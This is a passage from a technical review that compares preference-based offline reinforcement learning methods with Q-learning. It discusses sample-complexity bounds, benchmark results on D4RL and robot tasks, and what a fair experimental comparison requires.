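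Learning from feedback on whole trajectories can also take exponentially more data than learning from feedback on each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions and the reward depends on d unknown parameters. A number of trajectories proportional to d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough if the agent sees a reward after each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total. This is compatible with the earlier bound, which depends on coverability. An algorithm that sees the reward at each step can exploit the simple form of the reward function instead of relying on low coverability, but the total doesn't provide the information needed to do this. Chen and colleagues treat preferences as weaker feedback than totals, so replacing totals with comparisons would not obviously avoid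 the exponential growth.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask the same question about recorded data. Here each step can earn between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one number per trajectory whose average is the total. They prove that the required number of trajectories is of the order of

K × H⁴ / ε²

where K is the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state-action pair more often than the recordings do. If the recordings omit a move that the best policy needs, K is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. As in the online result, the program must also be able to represent the rewards, values and training targets.

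A matching lower bound shows that the factor H⁴ is unavoidable when K is at most 2. With a reward at every step, the established lower bound grows as H³, so having only one label per trajectory adds a factor of H. On a 500-step flight, that could mean 500 times as many recordings. The hard example has fixed outcomes, two actions and good coverage, so the extra factor comes only from combining all the rewards into one label.

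Ren and Xie prove a similar upper bound for Bradley–Terry preferences, with additional constants that depend on the comparison model. These constants matter for long flights because large differences in total reward make the answers nearly certain. If one flight's total reward is 10 higher, it is preferred 99.995% of the time under the model, so the answer gives almost no information about whether the difference is 10 or 20.

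These polynomial bounds apply when the learner maximises a sum of rewards. Ren and Xie also consider flights that succeed only if every step succeeds, and whose recordings contain only the final result. For a flight of H steps, a learner may then need more than 2^(H−2) recorded trajectories to come within 1/8 of the best success rate, even with fixed outcomes and good coverage. That is about 262,000 trajectories for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40. Preferences that only rank successes above failures would not help, because they can be calculated from the same results. A judge who noticed how many steps went well could provide more information.

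Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, the method AeroDPO uses to correct drone crashes, is a special case of CPL in which each segment is one move and both segments start from the same state. With single moves to compare, the program no longer has to work out which move in a sequence was at fault, but the designers must identify that move themselves, as they did in AeroDPO.

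### Combining preferences with numerical values

Some methods use the mathematics of preferences without asking anyone to compare trajectories. A method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 converts numerical rewards into rankings for route problems. If the reward is the length of a delivery route, a program can generate several routes, calculate their lengths and train the policy to favour the shorter ones. A 100 km route ranks above a 101 km route just as it ranks above a 150 km one, so small improvements still count when all the routes are already good. However, the method ignores the size of the difference and inherits any fault in the reward.

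Behavior Preference Regression, a method for offline learning, ranks actions by their Q-values and trains the policy on the resulting pairs. This changes how the policy uses the Q-function but still requires one. If the Q-function overrates an action, that action can rank above a better one.

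## Head-to-head comparisons with Q-learning as the baseline

When a study reports that a preference method beat Q-learning, the meaning of the result depends on which reward the Q-learner used. If it used the true reward, the comparison measures how much performance a designer loses by having only preferences. If it used a *binarised* reward, which only separates success from failure, the comparison can test whether contrasting trajectories makes better use of a sparse signal than learning values from it. If a network learned the reward from the same preferences, both methods start from the same judgements, as in the comparison of contrastive preference learning (CPL) with implicit Q-learning (IQL).

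### The same algorithms with true and learned rewards

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPPO, which trains a policy to match preferred recordings more closely than rejected ones. Stronger methods have since appeared, but the study is still useful because it ran two Q-learning algorithms with both kinds of reward.

DPPO first trains a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then uses the predictions to label many more pairs. For each segment it calculates a distance d, the average difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. If d₁ belongs to the preferred segment and d₂ to the rejected one, training maximises the logarithm of

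exp(−d₁) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−λd₂)]

With λ = 1, distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same fraction, 0.65, as distances of 1.2 and 1.8, so the policy could drift away from both segments without lowering the fraction. With λ = 0.5, the same drift lowers the fraction from 0.55 to 0.43. DPPO uses neither a reward nor a Q-function.

An and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for offline learning, with 100 to 500 human comparisons per dataset. The baselines were conservative Q-learning (CQL) and IQL. In one version they trained on the true reward, and in the other on a reward that a network called Preference Transformer had learned from the human comparisons. These are average scores over five runs, where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert:

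| Method | Locomotion (Gym) | Robot hand (Adroit) | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, true reward | 85.1 | 43.3 | 11.8 |
| IQL, true reward | 82.7 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| CQL, learned reward | 62.2 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| IQL, learned reward | 67.8 | 48.0 | 44.1 |
| DPPO | 78.8 | 75.7 | 51.0 |

On the locomotion tasks, CQL and IQL both beat DPPO when they used the true reward, so Q-learning itself was good enough for these tasks. DPPO beat both when they used a per-step reward learned from a few hundred comparisons. The recordings and algorithms were the same in both versions, so the change of reward accounts for the drop of 22.9 points for CQL and 14.9 for IQL.

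Other results in the study support this. When An and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true ones for a hopping robot, the two matched poorly. On one dataset with 200 comparisons, IQL learned to stand still, presumably because this scored well under the learned reward. *OPRIDE*, a 2026 paper on reducing the number of comparisons, also identifies over-optimisation of learned rewards as one of two main obstacles. The size of the loss still depends on the algorithm, since CQL lost more than IQL with the same kind of reward.

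The locomotion average combines very different results across datasets. On recordings that include an expert's runs, DPPO averaged 102.8, above CQL (100.2) and IQL (92.3), which both used the true reward. On recordings from an agent that was still learning, DPPO averaged 55.0, compared with 69.9 for CQL and 73.2 for IQL. DPPO stays close to recorded behaviour, which works well when some of the recordings are excellent, whereas a Q-learner with a correct reward can combine the best parts of mediocre recordings.

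Adroit is the exception to the overall pattern. In this task, a simulated hand with 24 controls manipulates a pen. DPPO scored higher than either Q-learning algorithm, even when those algorithms used the true reward. An and colleagues suggest that value learning works poorly with so many controls. However, IQL's scores with the true reward had standard deviations of about 37 points, so DPPO's lead over IQL is only about 1.9 times the standard error of the difference. An and colleagues also ran the Q-learning algorithms with default settings.

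Later results weaken the exception further. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists scores of 99.8 and 93.7 for IQL with learned rewards on the two pen datasets, where DPPO had scored 76.3 and 75.1. The labels were different, so this does not prove that IQL is better, but it shows that a Q-learner can control the hand.

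The locomotion results also changed. Tu and colleagues list IQL scores that average 81.2 on the six datasets in both papers, compared with 67.8 in the earlier study and 78.9 for DPPO. Their IQL scores came from a different benchmark with crowdsourced labels and a larger set of comparisons. The 81.2 average is close to the 82.7 that IQL reached with the true reward, as one would expect if the learned reward had been the main problem. DPPO did not use the new labels, so the two methods have not been compared on equal terms.

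An and colleagues also included an imitation control, which copied only the 10% of trajectories with the highest learned reward. It averaged 47.2 on the kitchen tasks, more than IQL with the learned reward, and beat DPPO by 53.4 to 49.4 on one of the two kitchen datasets. In another test, they added a component of DPPO to IQL's reward model that makes predictions similar for overlapping segments. This raised IQL's kitchen average from 44.1 to 49.4, only 1.6 points behind DPPO. Most of DPPO's advantage on the kitchen tasks may therefore have come from a better model of the preferences rather than from removing the Q-function.

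### Success and failure as the only signal

The locomotion rewards in D4RL give feedback at every step, so those results are weak evidence about sparse rewards. Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, compared the two approaches more directly. Their method, PREFORL, needs no human comparisons. It divides recorded trajectories into successes and failures, then trains a policy to favour the successes over failures that it partly generates itself.

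Paper Notes' summary of the paper describes two ways to turn a successful trajectory into a failed one. The first adds random noise to every action, which produces behaviour that no recording contains. The second keeps the states but replaces each action with the one a failed trajectory took in the most similar state. For a drone that flew safely through a gap, the first copy would have slightly wrong steering throughout, and the second would have the steering that failed flights used in similar positions. PREFORL then applies the CPL loss, with the original success as the preferred segment and the altered copy as the rejected one.

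The noisy copies counter CPL's tendency to favour unrecorded actions. In PREFORL, some of the rejected actions are not in the recordings, so training lowers their probability.

Qiu and colleagues tested PREFORL on the Adroit hand, locomotion, mazes and robot-arm tasks with camera images. For locomotion, they thresholded the dense reward to make it binary. The baselines included CQL, IQL, two actor-critic methods that keep the policy close to the data, CPL and plain imitation. On the image tasks, they compared PREFORL only with imitation. They report that PREFORL substantially outperformed the baselines in learning efficiency and final performance.

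The Q-learners had the binarised reward, so PREFORL did not benefit from human judgements that they lacked. This makes the result stronger evidence about sparse rewards than DPPO's. But PREFORL also assumes, unlike the Q-learners, that a slightly altered success is worse than the original. This is plausible for a hand gripping a pen, but less so for a drone in open air, where a small change of heading may make no difference or even improve the route.

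PREFORL uses failed flights only as examples of what to avoid, but some of the actions in them can be good. If a flight goes well until it crashes on landing, its early moves can still end up in a rejected segment. A Q-learner could combine those moves with a good landing from another flight.

Like PREFORL, CPL has no Q-function, so PREFORL's advantage over CPL must come from something else, most likely the artificial failures in its training data. These failures may also explain part of its advantage over the Q-learning methods. Training IQL or CQL on the same failures would show how much of the gain comes from removing the value function. The baselines include none of the recent Q-learning methods for long tasks.

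### Changing how Q-learning uses the learned reward

If the main problem is errors in the learned reward, a designer can keep the Q-function and make it less sensitive to them. *Offline Preference-based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) does this by replacing the TD loss. Suppose the true rewards for three moves are 0, 0 and 1, and the network predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both sets add up to 1, so comparisons of whole segments cannot distinguish them. The ordinary TD loss still trains each Q-value on the predicted reward for its own step, even though all three predictions are wrong.

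Kang and Oh's method, Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO), compares totals instead. Any set of values implies a reward for each move, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. PVO adds up these implied rewards over a segment to get a total I, and adds up the predicted rewards to get a total R. For two segments, the loss is

[(I₁ − I₂) − (R₁ − R₂)]²

The loss is zero when the values and the learned reward imply the same difference between the segments. In the example, PVO would not force the values to match the wrong reward at each step. A total can still be divided among the moves in many ways, so the method depends on overlapping segments and the network's tendency to generalise to select one.

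The loss also suits the error law for long chains, because it penalises differences between sums of residuals over whole segments, while the TD loss penalises each residual separately. Kang and Oh hypothesise that ordinary TD updates amplify reward errors as they pass values back, and that PVO spreads those errors over the trajectory.

On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments, PVO had a higher average success rate than IQL with a learned reward, DPPO and three other preference methods. PVO and IQL used the same networks and settings, so comparing their results isolates the effect of changing the loss. Adding PVO's loss to two other value-learning methods also improved them substantially. On one task, PVO performed almost as well with as few as about 100 comparisons.

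Kang and Oh also proved that the number of comparisons and the number of trajectories PVO needs to find a policy within ε of the best both grow as 1/ε². The proof assumes that the recordings adequately cover every policy the method might consider. This is a stronger condition than covering only the best policy, and old flight logs may not meet it.

Tu and colleagues deal with a different effect of reward errors. Suppose a recorded flight from A to the goal via B has a total reward of 4. A second flight earns 1.5 from A to C but then turns away. A third starts elsewhere, passes through C and earns 2 from there to the goal. Joining the two legs through C gives a route worth 3.5, which is worse than the route via B. But if the learned reward for the leg from C to the goal is 3 instead of 2, the joined route appears to be worth 4.5, and a Q-learner chooses it. Q-learning can make this mistake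 because it can combine parts of different recordings, which is normally an advantage.

The DTR method limits this by adding a *Decision Transformer*, a network that predicts actions from recent experience and a target for the remaining reward. This network mostly reproduces whole trajectories from the recordings. DTR relies mainly on this imitation early in training, then gradually gives more weight to a Q-function trained with multi-step targets. To choose an action, it generates one candidate for each of five reward targets and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

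On nine locomotion datasets with learned rewards, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPPO | 64.9 |
| Decision Transformer, no Q-function | 67.5 |
| IQL | 73.3 |
| Transformer with a Q-function (Pb-QT) | 78.3 |
| DTR | 82.9 |

The labels were not identical, because Tu and colleagues copied six of DPPO's nine scores from the original study. They ran all three transformer methods themselves, so the comparison between those is more reliable, and it suggests that a Q-function helps even when the reward is imperfect. Keeping the Q-function's weight constant lowered DTR's score to 79.6, so changing the weight gradually added a few points.

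The Adroit results were less uniform. On one pen dataset, the Decision Transformer, which has no Q-function, scored 104.6, while DTR scored 86.6. On human demonstrations of opening a door, DTR scored higher, with 33.3 against 14.2. Even with the same robot hand, whether value learning helps evidently depends on the task and the dataset.

### Preferences that train a Q-table

Preferences can also supply the reward for ordinary tabular Q-learning. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) generate these preferences with a *finite automaton*, a diagram of the stages of a task and the events that lead from one stage to the next. In one of their grid worlds, an agent has to collect a key, a sword and a shield before it can defeat a dragon, and the automaton tracks which steps are complete.

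A program scores each trajectory as

w₁ × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w₂ × (distance to the next subgoal)

with w₁ much larger than w₂. It uses the scores only to rank trajectories. A network then learns a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked trajectories, and Q-learning maximises this reward. The state includes the current stage of the automaton, so the agent can act differently before and after it has the key. For continuous tasks, an actor-critic method replaces the Q-table.

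Alinejad and colleagues report better results with a learned reward than with hand-written rewards or *reward machines*, which assign points directly to the automaton's transitions. Q-learning also trains the agents that use the learned reward, so the experiment compares ways of producing a reward rather than Q-learning against another algorithm.

The sources of reward did not contain the same information. Suppose two trajectories both collect the key and take the same number of steps, but one ends two cells from the next subgoal and the other nine. The reward machine in the study gave 1 for each completed transition and −0.1 per step, so both trajectories would score the same. The hand-written reward, which gave 3 for each correct subgoal and 9 for finishing, did not use distance either. The ranking places the nearer one higher. A fairer baseline would add the same distance to the reward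 machine as a potential-based shaping term. Without that test, the advantage could come from the distance alone and not from the use of preferences.

Alinejad and colleagues also proved, under strong assumptions, that the method finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite world. The learned total must be close to the true total for most trajectories, although a ranking alone does not determine how much the totals differ. The agent must also explore as thoroughly as the original convergence theorem for Q-learning requires.

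### Learning the dynamics before the preferences

A few hundred comparisons contain little information for learning a reward for every state. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reduce how much must be learned from the comparisons. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns a *successor measure* from recordings without rewards or preferences. This measure estimates how often each state and action will occur in the future, with later occurrences discounted.

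A Q-value is the sum of these expected discounted occurrences, each multiplied by its reward. On the ten-by-ten grid with γ = 0.9, the final move of an 18-move route counts as 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, of an occurrence when measured from the first move. If the final move earns 1 and all others earn 0, the Q-value of the first move is also about 0.17. Once the program has learned the successor measure, it can calculate Q-values for a new reward without passing them back along the route again.

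The network compresses the successor measure so that a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, can describe a task. FB-PbRL uses the comparisons to choose these numbers and then to fine-tune the network for the chosen task. It has no separate reward model, but it still calculates Q-values and learns the successor measure by bootstrapping.

Yang and colleagues used trajectories recorded from agents that had explored without a task, so few were good examples to copy. The table gives average returns with 2,000 comparisons. OPRL trains IQL on a reward learned from preferences.

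| Tasks | DPPO | OPRL | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (running robot) | 202 | 276 | 622 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 242 | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot) | 309 | 631 | 847 |
| Point mass (reaching a target) | 16 | 338 | 571 |

The point-mass tasks most resemble finding a flight path, and DPPO failed on them almost completely. OPRL did better than DPPO in every group, but had the advantage of choosing which pairs to ask about. These results fit the earlier pattern in which DPPO did well on expert recordings and poorly on mediocre ones. FB-PbRL also depended on the data, and averaged only 6 on one of the four point-mass targets, a result Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to sparse recordings of that area.

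In a more controlled test, Yang and colleagues kept the pretrained network and the fine-tuning but used the comparisons to learn a conventional reward model. The average fell from 622 to 537 on the cheetah tasks and from 847 to 714 on the quadruped tasks. This again suggests that converting comparisons into a reward lowers performance.

FB-PbRL also had higher averages than five methods that used true rewards on the cheetah and quadruped tasks, but not on the walker or point-mass tasks. The other methods used the rewards only to select a task description, while FB-PbRL also fine-tuned its network, so this comparison does not show that preferences are more informative than rewards.

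### What a fair comparison requires

Preference labels can contain information that a sparse reward lacks. Kang and Oh generated their labels with a program that compared the true returns of two segments, as did Yang and colleagues in most of their tests. If the true reward is dense, this can give the preference method an unfair advantage over a Q-learner with a sparse reward. Suppose one drone stops 3 cells from the goal and another stops 12 cells away, so both score 0 under the sparse reward. A program that uses a distance-based reward would label the first flight as better, and that label gives some information about where the goal is.

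To prevent this, researchers can calculate the labels from the sparse reward, which would make these two flights a tie. They can also give the Q-learner a reward learned from the same labels, as both of these studies did in their main comparisons. If the aim is to find out whether human judgement adds something useful to a sparse reward, the experiment is meant to test the difference in information. The result then supports collecting the judgements, but it does not show that the preference algorithm uses information better than Q-learning.

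**Human labels.** Results with programmed labels may not carry over to human ones. When An and colleagues replaced their human labels with programmed ones, CQL with a learned reward did much worse, while DPPO and IQL changed little. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) notes that most earlier work had not examined the effect of labelling errors. Yang and colleagues did, and FB-PbRL still beat the other preference methods on the quadruped tasks when 20% of the labels were wrong, though random errors are easier to average out than a consistent human bias.

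Human labels can also reflect the benchmark's reward. For the kitchen tasks, An and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves, using a rule that favoured the robot that completed more of the required steps in order. The benchmark's reward is similar to this rule, so the experiment does not show what people would have preferred without it.

A fair test gives each method equal data, tuning and computing time. A method that chooses its own preference comparisons, or has several times as many, may win for that reason alone. Tuning can matter as much. PVO and IQL shared their settings, whereas An and colleagues used default settings for the Q-learners and added two adjustable components to DPPO. Researchers tuning in a simulator can also use the true reward indirectly by keeping the settings that score highest on it, which a designer without a reward function could not do.

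The choice of when to stop training affects the result. DTR averaged 82.9 at the end of training and 85.1 at its best point. Computing times also need careful comparison. FB-PbRL overtook its strongest competitor on the walker tasks after about an hour of fine-tuning, but that hour excludes pretraining.

Comparing a method with imitation of the best recordings shows how much it gains beyond copying. A Q-learner trained with a deliberately wrong reward is another useful control. Offline learners can perform well even with a wrong reward because they stay close to recordings that are already good. Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL for their main tests because of this effect, called *survival instinct*. On such data, a high score is weak evidence about the reward or the preferences.

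The simulator also has to match the recordings. An and colleagues found that D4RL's ant mazes used one fixed goal in testing, although the recordings assumed a random goal for each attempt. After they corrected the mismatch, IQL's average score on four mazes fell from 60.8 to 7.3, while imitating the best recordings averaged 10.0. A comparison on the uncorrected mazes would greatly overstate how well Q-learning finds a path to a changing goal.

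A preference method may beat standard CQL or IQL on a long task only because it avoids the weakness of one-step targets, which newer forms of Q-learning also reduce. Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning would be a more suitable baseline for a long flight with a reward only at the goal. It should train on the same recordings as the preference method and get extra practice in the simulator only if the preference method does too.

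**An independent final measure.** The D4RL scores in these studies are based on the true reward, which favours a Q-learner trained on that reward. A policy trained on human preferences may score lower because it learned something that people value but the reward omits. If researchers instead judge that policy with the same model that supplied its training labels, the comparison favours the preference-trained policy. Better measures for a drone would be arrivals, collisions, energy use, and blind comparisons of finished flights by people who did not provide the training labels.
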